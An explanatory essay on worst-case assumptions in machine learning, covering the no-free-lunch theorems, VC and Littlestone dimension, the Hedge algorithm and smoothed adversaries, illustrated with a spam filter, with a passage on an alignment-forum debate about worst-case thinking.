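# Worst-case assumptions in machine learning and the no-free-lunch theorems

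## What does it mean to assume the worst about a learning problem?

In machine learning, programs get their behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Nobody can write down every mark of an unwanted email, for example, but a program can learn a usable rule from a few thousand messages that people have already sorted. The rule is worth having only if it works on new messages. Whether it does depends on how the new messages relate to the old ones, and the designer has to assume something about that relationship.

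A designer who makes a worst-case assumption imagines an adversary who arranges the problem so that the learner does as badly as possible, then looks for a learner that still does tolerably well. Computer scientists routinely make such assumptions in cryptography and the analysis of algorithms. In machine learning, however, the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does well on every problem, so researchers who want worst-case protection let the adversary control only part of the problem and keep ordinary assumptions about the rest.

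### The parts of a learning problem

In a spam filter, for example, the input x is an email, including its text, sender and arrival time. The label y is the correct answer for that email, "spam" or "legitimate". A model is a rule that takes an input and returns a guess at the label. Most models contain adjustable numbers, which are together written as θ. In a simple filter, these might be one weight per word, so that "invoice" counts slightly towards legitimate and "jackpot" heavily towards spam. The loss measures how bad a single guess is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, though a real filter might use a larger loss for hiding a job offer than for letting an advertisement through.

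The environment is everything outside the learner that determines its data and its score: which emails arrive, what their labels are, in what order they come, and whether the senders react to the filter. Textbooks usually shrink all this to one probability distribution, P, over pairs of email and label. The risk of a model is then its expected loss on a new pair from P:

R(θ, P) = the expected value of loss(θ; x, y) when the pair (x, y) comes from P

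With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the share of future mail that the filter gets wrong. The designer can't compute it directly because P is unknown, but does have n sorted emails. The standard assumption is that these are independent draws from P, meaning that each comes from the same distribution as the future mail and none affects another.

The empirical distribution is the stand-in for P. It gives each of the n observed emails a weight of 1/n and gives everything else zero. Empirical risk minimization, or ERM, means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on those emails:

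choose θ to minimize (1/n) × [loss on email 1 + loss on email 2 + … + loss on email n]

For a filter that the designer fixes in advance, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality explains why a low average error on old mail suggests a low risk on new mail. Given 10,000 independent emails, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than 2 percentage points is at most 2e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²), which is less than one in a thousand. ERM picks its filter after looking at the data, so the bound has to cover every candidate at once. With a million candidates and a tolerance of 4 points, the chance that even one candidate's measured rate differs from its true rate by more than that is under one in ten million. These figures hold for every P, provided that the emails are independent and future mail comes from the same P.

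The bound also requires a limited list of candidates. Consider a filter that stores all 10,000 training emails with their labels and treats any other email as legitimate. It lets through every new piece of spam, but its loss on the training data is zero, so nothing in those data counts against it. To reject it, the learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. In ERM, whoever draws up the list supplies this bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that many standard algorithms work this way, because in each application the user supplies both the data and a model that contains the bias.

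### Three ways to judge a filter

Suppose the designer has two finished spam filters, one that judges a message by its words and one that judges it by the sender's history. Last month's mail was ordinary, but spammers sometimes disguise their wording (writing "j4ckp0t" for "jackpot"), and the word filter performs badly when they do. The error rates here are invented for illustration.

| Filter | Ordinary mail | Disguised wording | Average, if disguise has a 5% chance | Worst case |
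|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | 40% |
| Sender filter | 5% | 8% | 5.15% | 8% |

The word filter is easily the better of the two on the data at hand, which are all ordinary emails. To compare the filters this way, the designer only has to set aside some sorted emails, run both filters on them, count the mistakes, and trust that next month's emails will resemble last month's.

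Judging by the average takes more information, because the designer has to list the environments that might occur and say how probable each one is. If the chance of disguise is 5%, or anything else below one in nine, the word filter does better on average. The result therefore depends on the weights, and weights that look neutral may not be. In lecture slides on the no-free-lunch theorems, Sterkenburg considers giving every possible learning situation equal weight, which leaves every method with the same expected error of 1/2. He calls this weighting, for the purpose of learning, "really a worst-case assumption".

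The sender filter has the lower worst-case error rate, 8% against the word filter's 40%. To make this comparison, the designer needs the list of environments but not their probabilities, which helps when nobody has a sound basis for estimating them. But the choice of filter then depends entirely on which environments are listed. If the designer adds one in which spammers hijack trusted accounts, so that the sender filter errs on 60% of mail and the word filter on 45%, the word filter has the lower worst-case error rate, however rare hijacking may be.

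The list is the uncertainty set, 𝒫: the set of environments that the designer's assumptions leave possible. In symbols, the worst-case standard is

min over models θ of [ max over environments P in 𝒫 of R(θ, P) ]

Reading the formula from the inside out, we first find each model's highest risk over the environments in 𝒫, then choose the model for which that highest risk is lowest, called the minimax choice. The order matters because the adversary picks P after the learner commits to θ, and knows θ when picking. If the adversary can also change the training data, θ has to stand for the whole learning procedure, because the resulting filter depends on that data.

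A worst-case guarantee is stronger than one about averages. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so a filter with a worst-case error of 8% over 𝒫 has an average error of at most 8%, however the environments in 𝒫 are weighted. But a low average error doesn't guarantee a low worst-case error. The word filter averages under 3% and still fails on two emails in five when the disguises appear.

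The size of 𝒫 affects how demanding the formula is. If 𝒫 has one member, the adversary has nothing to choose, and the problem is ordinary risk minimization with a fully specified environment. ERM is the case where that member is the empirical distribution.

At the opposite end, 𝒫 contains every environment and the designer assumes nothing. For any filter that gives definite answers, 𝒫 then includes an environment where every email has the opposite label to the one the filter gives, so the filter is always wrong. A coin toss is wrong half the time in every environment, so it beats every such filter by the minimax standard. Training the filter on sorted mail first does not help with emails unlike any it has seen, because nothing connects their labels to the ones it knows. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. Few people would mind a filter doing worse than a coin toss in such environments.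 AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* points out that the problems on which an algorithm does worse may be purely random or designed to trick it.

Partial specification is the intermediate case, in which the designer assumes some properties of the environment and requires the guarantee to hold for every environment that has them. Dropping a property makes 𝒫 larger, which can raise the best worst-case risk but never lower it. A useful 𝒫 must therefore be large enough to contain the environment where the filter will be used, and small enough to give a guarantee better than chance. The Hoeffding calculation is also a partial specification, since it assumes nothing about P itself but a great deal about how the data are drawn from P. It bounds only the gap between measured and true error, so it doesn't guarantee that any filter on the list is good.

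### What an adversary could hold in the spam filter

To say what goes into 𝒫, it helps to break the environment into facets, meaning parts about which one can make separate assumptions. In the spam filter an adversary might hold any of these:

- The wording of messages. A spammer who can test emails against the filter rewrites each one until it gets through. The training data stay honest, and only the inputs that the filter meets in use change.
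- The mix of senders. The owner of the mailbox changes jobs, and half the mail now comes from strangers. If any given email would still earn the same label as before, this is covariate shift: the inputs change, and the relation of labels to inputs does not. No one need intend any harm for it to happen. The adversary is then only a device for covering every mix at once.
- Some of the training labels. Spammers open accounts and press "not spam" on their own messages. The designer caps the damage by assuming a contamination fraction, ε, the largest share of the data that the adversary controls. With ε at 5%, that is 500 emails in 10,000. It is enough to mislead ERM. Take a filter that makes 200 mistakes on the true labels and another that makes 600. If the adversary reverses the labels of 300 emails that the better filter gets right and the worse one gets wrong, the counts become 500 and 300,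 and ERM picks the worse filter.
- The order of arrival. Emails come one at a time, and the filter has to judge each before anyone reveals its label. An opponent who watches the earlier judgements can choose the next email accordingly. The assumption of independent draws is gone, and with it the reason for trusting an average over past mail.
- The meaning of "spam". A shop's newsletter is welcome to one reader and a nuisance to another, and the same reader may tire of it. Here the relation of labels to inputs changes. If it can change without limit, the old labels carry no information about the new ones.

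An adversary may control any combination of these five facets, including none, which gives 32 possibilities. The designer must also decide how far the adversary can go with each facet, such as how many words a spammer may change in one message. "Assume the worst" is therefore an incomplete instruction in machine learning until someone specifies what to assume the worst about, and within what limits.

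### Is the worst case a simple assumption?

Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, sorted the reasons people give for assuming that things will go as badly as possible. One reason was generality. For example, a cryptographer who assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message gets a method that also works when nobody is listening. A commenter under the post added that the worst case is "often radically easier to think about" than realistic cases. The commenter considered it the second-simplest assumption about the facts, after the best case, in which the problem never comes up. The commenter's understanding was that proofs about average cases are painful and tend to arrive long after proofs about worst cases.

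Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, replied that this depends on the field. In machine learning, he wrote, the no-free-lunch theorem usually makes a problem impossible to solve under worst-case assumptions. He accepted assuming the worst about one particular facet of the environment, as people do in partial specification and robust statistics (the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data is bad). But he argued that this is no longer the second-simplest assumption, because there are many facets to choose from. He called it "way harder than just working with the empirical distribution in front of you".

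The commenter's description fits a field like the study of sorting algorithms very well. Ten different numbers can stand in 3,628,800 orders. A worst-case guarantee covers all of them, and that choice needs no defense because the problem itself fixes the set. The guarantee is also useful. Insertion sort, a simple method that slots each number into its place among those already in order, needs at most 45 comparisons for any of those orders and always finishes with a sorted list. An average-case result needs an extra assumption about which orders are common.

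In machine learning, nearly the reverse is true. The only set that needs no defence is the set of all environments, and the minimax answer over that set is a coin toss. Someone has to choose any smaller set, and they can't fully check that choice against the data, because the data come from one environment and the choice is a claim about others. Minimax is also harder to compute. ERM minimizes one average, which a computer can calculate from the sorted emails, whereas minimax requires a search through 𝒫 for every θ considered. On simplicity alone, then, Steinhardt has the stronger argument for machine learning.

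Whether his claim of impossibility holds depends on what counts as solving the problem. David Dalrymple, another alignment researcher, replied in the same thread that worst-case optimality is trivially easy to achieve. Someone else proposed that a learner could still aim for low regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in some comparison class, judged in hindsight. What exactly do the theorems rule out, and are these goals still achievable? If the adversary controls one facet of the problem, for which facets is the problem still solvable, and how much of each can the adversary control? Steinhardt based his remark about difficulty on his own attempts and gave no figures. How much accuracy does the protection sacrifice, how much data and computation does it require, and when is the danger serious enough to justify this?

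## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

People use the name "no-free-lunch theorem" for two different results. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside their training data, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. The other result, the worst-case theorem, is that for every learning algorithm there is a problem on which it does badly, even though some rule solves that problem perfectly. Critics of Wolpert's theorem mostly object to the equal weighting. Their objection doesn't apply to the worst-case theorem, which concerns single problems rather than an average.

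### Counting what the training data leave open

Suppose a spam filter uses only three yes-or-no features of an email: whether it contains a link, whether the sender is in the address book, and whether it mentions money. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible emails. If these features determine whether an email is spam, the correct labelling of the eight emails is one of 2^8 = 256. If the filter is given the correct labels for six of the emails, four labellings still fit, one for each way of labelling the other two.

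Say the trained filter calls unseen email A legitimate and unseen email B spam:

| True label of A | True label of B | Filter's error on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| legitimate | spam | 0 |
| legitimate | legitimate | 0.5 |
| spam | spam | 0.5 |
| spam | legitimate | 1 |

A filter with different guesses about A and B would get the same four errors in a different order, so every filter averages 1/2. This holds whatever the six known labels are and however cleverly the filter uses them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do the same count for bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*.

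The odds of guessing correctly get worse as the number of possible answers grows. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Three observations show that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations. Only one in 19 of them maps 0 to 0, which is what most people would guess, and just as many map 0 to 9.

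Wolpert's theorem extends the count to problems of any finite size and to labels that are partly random. For any learning algorithm and any number of training examples smaller than the number of possible inputs, the expected error on inputs outside the training set, averaged uniformly over all environments, is exactly 1/2 (for two labels and the 0-or-1 loss). Wolpert concluded from this that cross-validation, the standard practice of comparing methods on data held back from training and keeping the best, has no better formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst.

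The result depends entirely on the equal weighting. Giving each of the 256 labellings the same probability amounts to tossing a fair coin for each of the eight emails, and six tosses carry no information about the other two. Anyone who averages this way has therefore assumed from the start that learning is impossible. Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers another weighting must justify it, and that as many alternative weightings favour any one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument counts weightings equally, just as the original counted problems equally, and that whoever claims all algorithms are equivalent should have to justify that claim. Their reply seems right. Wolpert did say plainly that algorithms differ in practice, and that he was concerned with what one can prove while assuming nothing about the problem.

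### A problem that defeats the learner

The worst-case theorem needs no weighting. A standard version is Theorem 5.1 in Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). For any learning algorithm given m training examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs, there is an environment in which some function labels everything correctly and yet, with probability at least 1/7, the algorithm has a risk of at least 1/8. This risk covers all inputs, including those in the training data.

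The proof takes five steps.

1. The adversary picks 2m inputs, makes them equally likely, and gives every other input no chance of occurring.
2. A fair coin sets the label of each of the 2m inputs, and the learner gets m random examples with those labels. At least m of the inputs never appear among the examples.
3. On an input it hasn't seen, the learner is wrong with probability 1/2, because that coin toss is independent of everything in the training data. Unseen inputs make up at least half of what the learner will meet in use, so its expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
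4. That figure is an average over all 2^(2m) labellings. An average can't exceed its largest term, so for at least one labelling, f, the learner's expected error is 1/4 or more. The adversary fixes f and puts the coin away. The function f itself makes no mistakes.
5. Let q be the probability that the training data leave the learner with an error of at least 1/8. The error never exceeds 1, and the rest of the time it is below 1/8, so the expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8. Since it is also at least 1/4, q is at least 1/7.

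The coin looks like Wolpert's uniform average, but it is used here to prove that a bad labelling exists, which doesn't require assuming that real labels are random. With 10,000 training emails, the adversary needs only 20,000 equally likely emails for the argument to work.

An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns f would score perfectly in this environment, so the learner's inductive bias makes it fail on a problem that another algorithm could solve. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer to read the no-free-lunch results this way: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a problem where it does not do well but another such algorithm does. This is weaker than Wolpert's claim of equivalence, and it can hold even when some methods are better than others. The philosopher Gordon Belot found an example of this among computable methods for predicting endless sequences of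 zeros and ones. For each method, he found another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases too, so no method is best.

### VC dimension: how much freedom the adversary needs

The proof requires 2m inputs that the adversary can label in any way. If the designer assumes that the true labelling belongs to a limited class of functions, the adversary may lose that freedom. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how much of it remains. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every possible labelling of the set. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

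An email can be plotted as a point, with its length on one axis and its number of links on the other. Suppose each filter draws a straight line through the plot and labels every email on one side as spam. Such filters can produce all eight labellings of three points, provided the points don't lie on one line. They can't produce all sixteen labellings of any four points. If the four are the corners of a square, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of these filters is therefore 3. A list of a million filters of any kind has a VC dimension of at most 19, because 20 emails have 1,048,576 possible labellings and each filter produces only one of them.

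A model's parameter count can be a poor guide to its VC dimension. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the example of sine waves sin(αx), whose only parameter is α. Some choice of α can fit arbitrarily large sets of labelled points, so the class has infinite VC dimension.

If a class has VC dimension d, the five steps go through for any m up to d/2, with f now a member of the class. With an infinite VC dimension they go through for every m, and no amount of data is enough for a guarantee. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the converse in 1971. If the dimension is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class has a training error that differs from its risk by at most

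c × √[(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / m]

where c is a constant. This holds for every distribution P from which the examples are independent draws. ERM over such a class therefore comes close to the best function in the class, given enough data.

ERM's guarantee can hold for every P, even though every learner has a P that defeats it, because the guarantee is relative to the class. In a hostile environment the straight-line filters may all be bad, and ERM then picks one of the least bad. But training error is close to risk for every filter in the class, so if they are all bad, the training error will probably be high, and the designer can notice this and try another class. With a class of infinite VC dimension, the designer may learn nothing about risk from a training error of zero.

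### Learners that converge on every problem

Some learners, called universally consistent, approach the lowest achievable risk in every environment as data accumulate, provided that the examples are independent draws from the same P as future cases. One is the nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies a new email by a vote among the most similar stored emails. It is universally consistent if the number of voters grows at the right pace with the amount of data. The worst-case theorem seems to rule out such learners.

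The two results are compatible because they put the choices in a different order. In the worst-case theorem, the designer fixes the number of examples, and the adversary then picks an environment too large for that number. If the designer collects a million emails, for example, the adversary can pick an environment with two million equally likely ones. In the consistency result, the environment is fixed first, and the number of examples then grows without limit. The learner eventually converges in any single environment, but the number of examples it needs depends on P, which the designer doesn't know. As Sterkenburg notes, convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and performance up to any given sample size can be arbitrarily bad.

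Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that consistency is a weak requirement, using a learner just like the memorizing filter, which treats every new email as legitimate. Few people would call this learning, but the filter is universally consistent on any domain whose members could in principle all be listed, because it eventually sees every member with any real chance of recurring. Emails form such a domain, since each is a finite string of characters.

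A dispute about language models has the same structure. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) start from a theorem that, for some set of correct answers, every language model errs on infinitely many inputs. They prove that good enough training data and a suitable algorithm can still make the probability of an error arbitrarily small if the designer knows how input lengths are distributed. Knowing the distribution helps because only finitely many strings are shorter than any given limit, so an infinite set of failures can consist almost entirely of long inputs that rarely occur.

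Suzuki and colleagues' result assumes nothing about which answers are correct, so by the worst-case theorem it can require an enormous amount of data. For example, there are about 2 × 10^28 strings of 20 lower-case letters. If all are equally likely and the right answers follow no pattern, a learner needs on the order of 10^28 examples to guarantee a low error. Suzuki and colleagues make a good case that the infinite set of errors is not in itself a practical obstacle, but a useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes still requires some assumption about the answers.

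### Optimal or acceptable?

Steinhardt claims that worst-case assumptions usually make machine-learning problems impossible, and Dalrymple replies that worst-case optimality is trivially easy. These claims are compatible because Steinhardt and Dalrymple are using different standards.

Suppose 𝒫, the uncertainty set, contains every environment. The argument in the proof gives a stronger figure if the adversary uses more inputs. With N equally likely inputs and m training examples, the learner can have seen at most a share m/N of them, so for some labelling its expected error is at least

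½ × (1 − m/N)

For 10,000 training emails and a million possible ones, that is 49.5%. The adversary can bring the figure arbitrarily close to 50% by raising N, so no learner can guarantee an expected error below 1/2. The coin toss guarantees exactly 1/2, so it is trivially minimax-optimal, which is Dalrymple's point.

An acceptable learner has to meet a fixed level, say at most 5% errors, in every environment in 𝒫. No such learner exists here, since the best possible guarantee is 50%, and this is what Steinhardt means by "impossible". Even in a small uncertainty set, the learner with the best worst case can fail to be acceptable. Against disguised spam, the sender filter was the better of two filters, but its worst case of 8% would still be too high for a designer who needs 5%. Low regret is a different goal again, because it sets no fixed level of error.

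Steinhardt's standard is the one that matters to someone who has to build something. Minimax over all environments can't distinguish an email filter that always tosses a coin from one that stores the labels it has seen, predicts the majority label where they conflict, and tosses a coin only for new emails. The second filter's expected error never exceeds 1/2, and it beats the first whenever correctly labelled emails recur. Minimax still ranks them equally because each does no better than chance in the worst environment. To get a better guarantee, the designer has to remove environments from 𝒫.

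### Where can the bias come from?

Every learner that does better than chance on new cases needs an inductive bias, and the dispute is about what could justify one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to look for a bias that suits the world in general. They borrow a point from the philosopher Elliott Sober's response to David Hume's argument about induction. Sober argued that every inference from past to future needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. On this view, whoever supplies ERM with its class of candidate functions has to defend that class, and one can justify ERM itself relative to it. ERM is then better justified than a rule that picks the candidate with the highest training error, because ERM finds something close to the best candidate and the other rule would not.

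That answers Wolpert's provocation about cross-validation, but it doesn't settle which class to choose. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19. The rules "x gives x" and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, but the first turns 0 into 0 and the second turns 0 into 9. The first rule belongs to a class of 361 straight-line rules, and the second to a class of 361 cubics that all begin with x³ − 4x². Because the classes are the same size, learning theory's guarantees against overfitting (choosing a rule that fits the training data much better than new data) are equally strong for both. The theory gives no reason to expect the true rule to be in one class rather than the other.

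Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) offer a general reason in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, arguing that real data are simple in a measurable sense and that neural networks favour simple data. Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The chance that a long random string of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is below one in 500,000. Labels drawn uniformly at random therefore almost never have a short program, and Goldblum and colleagues prove that on a large enough set of them no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

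Unlike uniformly random labels, real labels can often be compressed. A model that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, because a label takes few bits to store if the model gives it a high probability. A plain list of spam labels for 10,000 emails takes 10,000 bits. With a filter that gives the right label a probability of 95% every time, about 740 bits are enough, plus the bits that describe the filter. Goldblum and colleagues calculated such totals for trained networks, including the size of the compressed network. The totals were well below the size of the plain list for most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They could therefore reject, with extreme confidence, the hypothesis that these labels were drawn uniformly at random.

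More surprisingly, they found that networks built for vision still generalized when trained on tables of data about advertising clicks, airline delays and other subjects, with each row rearranged as a small picture. A bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance. They also report that the language model GPT-3 assigns higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and that similar models do so even before training.

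This is good evidence that Wolpert's uniform average poorly describes the problems people work on. It is a weaker reply to the worst-case theorem, since Goldblum and colleagues don't deny that each learner fails on some problems. They also tested data sets that somebody had thought worth collecting, presumably because the data contained something to predict. Their findings concern whole learning problems, which they distinguish from the case of a trained model given test inputs chosen to fool it. In that case, a simple training set does not by itself protect the model.

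Ebtekar and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They ask what low complexity is relative to, and why we should expect it next time. If the answer is that a preference for simplicity has worked so far, they apply the counting argument again, treating each complete problem as a single observation. After any number of solved problems, every possible next problem is still consistent with the record, and each occurs in equally many of the continuations. They call this meta-no-free-lunch and apply it to evolution too, since selection can strengthen a bias that was there at the start but can't create one. Suppose each creature in a vast population is wired to compute some function on the numbers from 0 to 18, and survives the day only if it gives the right answer. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days have a one in 19 chance of surviving the fourth,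 the same as if they had guessed.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose using Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting a sequence bit by bit that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It runs every possible program as a predictor and mixes the predictions, giving a program of L bits a starting weight of roughly 2^(−L). To encode what actually happens, the mixture needs at most about L more bits in total than any given program of length L. This holds for every sequence, even one that an adversary chooses. Ebtekar and colleagues add a store of background information that the programs can consult, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web, so that "simple" means "easy to describe using what we already have". They prove that a rival can beat the mixture by a wide margin only if the rival's code contains information about the data that the store lacks. They conclude that no realistic alternative would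 be much better, but they don't claim that the predictions will be accurate.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) is unconvinced by the general programme, and begins from the fact that no computer can carry out the method exactly. An argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why no computable substitute will do. Given any predictor that a computer can run, an adversary can calculate its prediction for the next bit and supply whichever bit the predictor gave a probability of 50% or less, so the predictor never does better than a coin toss. Yet a definite program generates the sequence, so another program predicts every bit of it correctly. This argument is the worst-case theorem in a different setting.

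His other doubts concern approximations. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and for a particular sequence two languages can differ by any amount. The background store partly addresses this problem, since what the observer already has then fixes the language. It doesn't help with the next problem, which is that any finite approximation loses the universal guarantee, and any method a computer can run counts as an approximation under some choice of language and time limit. Sterkenburg concludes that "approximate Solomonoff induction" is hardly advice at all, and that designers do better to ask what bias their learner has and what kind of data it suits. Ebtekar and colleagues could answer that their theorem at least gives a common standard for comparing such biases, though they describe the evidence that current AI systems come near it as preliminary. Until that evidence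 is stronger, a designer who wants a guarantee for a spam filter has to base the assumptions on what is known about email and its senders.

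## What can a learner promise when an opponent chooses what it sees?

A learner can guarantee low regret even if the adversary picks every email and every label. Low regret, which a commenter under Shlegeris's post proposed as the goal, means doing almost as well as the best fixed rule in a comparison class. That rule may be good or bad, and a learner can't guarantee good predictions in every environment.

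Suppose a learner has N ready-made spam rules, and emails arrive one at a time. For each email, the learner picks a rule and uses its guess. It then sees the true label and can tell which of the N rules were wrong. If the best rule errs on 300 of 10,000 emails and the learner errs on 420, the learner's regret is the difference, 120. This setting, called online learning, doesn't require the emails to be independent or to come from any distribution.

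### How Hedge keeps regret low

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published an algorithm for this problem, called Hedge, in 1997. It works as follows.

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. When an email arrives, pick a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and use its guess.
3. When the true label appears, multiply the weight of each rule that erred by e^(−η), where η is a positive number that the designer sets in advance. Leave the other weights alone.
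4. Go back to step 2 for the next email.

Here are three rules, A, B and C, with η set so that each error halves a rule's weight:

| Email | Weights of A, B, C | Rules that err | Learner's chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | A | 33% |
| 2 | ½, 1, 1 | A and C | 60% |
| 3 | ¼, 1, ½ | B | 57% |

The learner expects about 1.5 errors over the three emails. B and C each make one, so the expected regret is about 0.5.

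With the best choice of η, Hedge's expected regret after T emails is at most √(T ln N / 2), whatever the adversary does. For 10,000 emails and 100 rules, that is about 152 extra errors, or 1.5 percentage points. In this case η is about 0.06, so each error reduces a rule's weight by 6%, and a rule with 100 more errors than another has about 1/430 of the other's weight. Four times as many emails only double the bound, so the average regret per email shrinks towards zero. Increasing the number of rules from 100 to a million raises the bound for 10,000 emails only from 152 to 263.

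The proof follows the total weight of all the rules, which starts at N. Let p be the learner's chance of error on some email, which equals the share of the total weight on rules that get it wrong. Step 3 multiplies the total by 1 − p + p × e^(−η), and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that this factor is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). Adding up p over all T emails gives the learner's expected number of errors, L, so

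final total weight ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

If the best rule makes L* errors, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL*), and the total can't be smaller than that. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term grows when η is small, because the learner is slow to abandon bad rules, and the second grows when η is large, because the learner overreacts to a few errors. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) makes the terms equal, at about 76 each in the example. The argument needs no assumption about where the emails come from. The adversary may know the algorithm and all the weights, as long as it fixes each label before the learner makes its random draw.

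### Why the learner has to randomize

Without the random draw, an adversary can calculate each guess in advance and make it wrong, as in Putnam's argument against computable predictors. The information theorist Thomas Cover made the same argument in the 1960s. Against this adversary, a deterministic learner makes 10,000 errors over 10,000 emails. Of the two rules "everything is spam" and "everything is legitimate", exactly one errs on each email, so the better rule makes at most 5,000 errors and the learner's regret is at least 5,000.

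Suppose the learner runs Hedge on those two rules instead. The adversary can still give each email whichever label the learner is less likely to guess, which forces at least 5,000 errors on average. But Hedge's regret bound for two rules is 59, so the adversary can force that many errors only by choosing labels on which both rules err at least 4,941 times.

Low regret does not guarantee few errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that if the adversary picks the correct answers independently at random, a learner can do no better than guess. Over 10,000 emails with coin-toss labels, every learner expects 5,000 errors. Among 100 rules that also guess at random, the luckiest will make about 4,875, so the expected regret is about 125 for any learner. Hedge's bound of 152 is therefore close to the best possible, but the filter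 is still wrong half the time. A designer who wants at most 500 errors (5%) can rely on the bound only if some rule on the list makes 348 or fewer.

### One threshold and 1,000 errors

A longer list is more likely to contain a good rule, but Hedge's bound grows with the length of the list and is infinite for an infinite list. The easiest case is a finite list in which some rule makes no errors. The learner can then take a majority vote among the rules that haven't erred yet, and each wrong vote eliminates at least half of them. With 100 rules, the learner errs at most six times, even though it is deterministic, because the adversary has to keep one rule perfect.

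Now give each email a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and suppose the true rule is that emails scoring at or above some threshold are spam and the rest are legitimate. There are infinitely many possible thresholds. The adversary first sends an email that scores 0.5. If the learner guesses "spam", the adversary labels it "legitimate", which puts the threshold above 0.5, and next sends an email that scores 0.75. If the learner guesses "legitimate", the adversary labels it "spam" and next sends one that scores 0.25. By always sending the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still be, the adversary makes a deterministic learner wrong in each of 1,000 rounds, even though some threshold labels all 1,000 emails correctly. Randomizing only halves the number of errors, because an adversary who sets the labels by coin toss forces 500 errors on average.

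If the scores are independent draws from one distribution, the problem is easy. Let the learner predict "spam" only for scores at or above the lowest score it has seen on a spam email. It then errs only by letting spam through, and only when the new email has the lowest spam score so far. The lowest spam score among the first t emails is equally likely to belong to any of them, so the chance of an error in round t is at most 1/t. Over 1,000 rounds the expected number of errors is at most

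1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

This holds for every threshold and every distribution of scores. The true rule comes from the same class in both cases, and how well the learner can do depends on who picks the inputs.

VC dimension doesn't capture this difference. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, since none of them labels a lower score spam and a higher one legitimate. In 1988 Nick Littlestone introduced a measure that captures it. The measure uses trees that have an input at each branching point and one branch for each label. In a tree of depth d, every route from top to bottom passes d inputs. The class shatters the tree if, for each of the 2^d routes, it contains a function that gives the inputs on that route the labels of the branches taken. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one.

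VC dimension is defined using fixed sets of inputs, whereas in Littlestone's tree the next input can depend on the earlier labels, as it did in the adversary's binary search. That search can form a tree of any depth, so thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. When some function in the class labels every input correctly, the Littlestone dimension equals the number of errors an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner.

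The adversary relies partly on infinite precision, since its 1,000th score needs about 1,000 binary digits. If the filter rounds scores to six decimal places, only about a million different thresholds remain, and the majority-vote learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

### An adversary with an unsteady hand

Linear thresholds and neural networks both have infinite Littlestone dimension. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) points out that people often read this as an impossibility result. The paper studies a weaker adversary, whose chosen inputs are changed slightly at random before the learner sees them. The idea comes from the analysis of algorithms, where some methods are fast on almost every input and slow on a few contrived ones.

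*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) defines an adversary that chooses a probability distribution for the next input, which is then drawn at random. The distribution can't give any set of inputs more than 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. With σ = 1 the adversary has to use the uniform distribution, and as σ approaches 0 it gets nearly a free choice. At σ = 0.01, the adversary can put a probability of at most 100w on an interval of width w. After 20 rounds of binary search, the interval that could contain the threshold is about a millionth wide, so each later score has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing where the learner could still mislabel it.

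For a class with VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that some learner has regret of at most about

√(T × d × ln(T/(dσ)))

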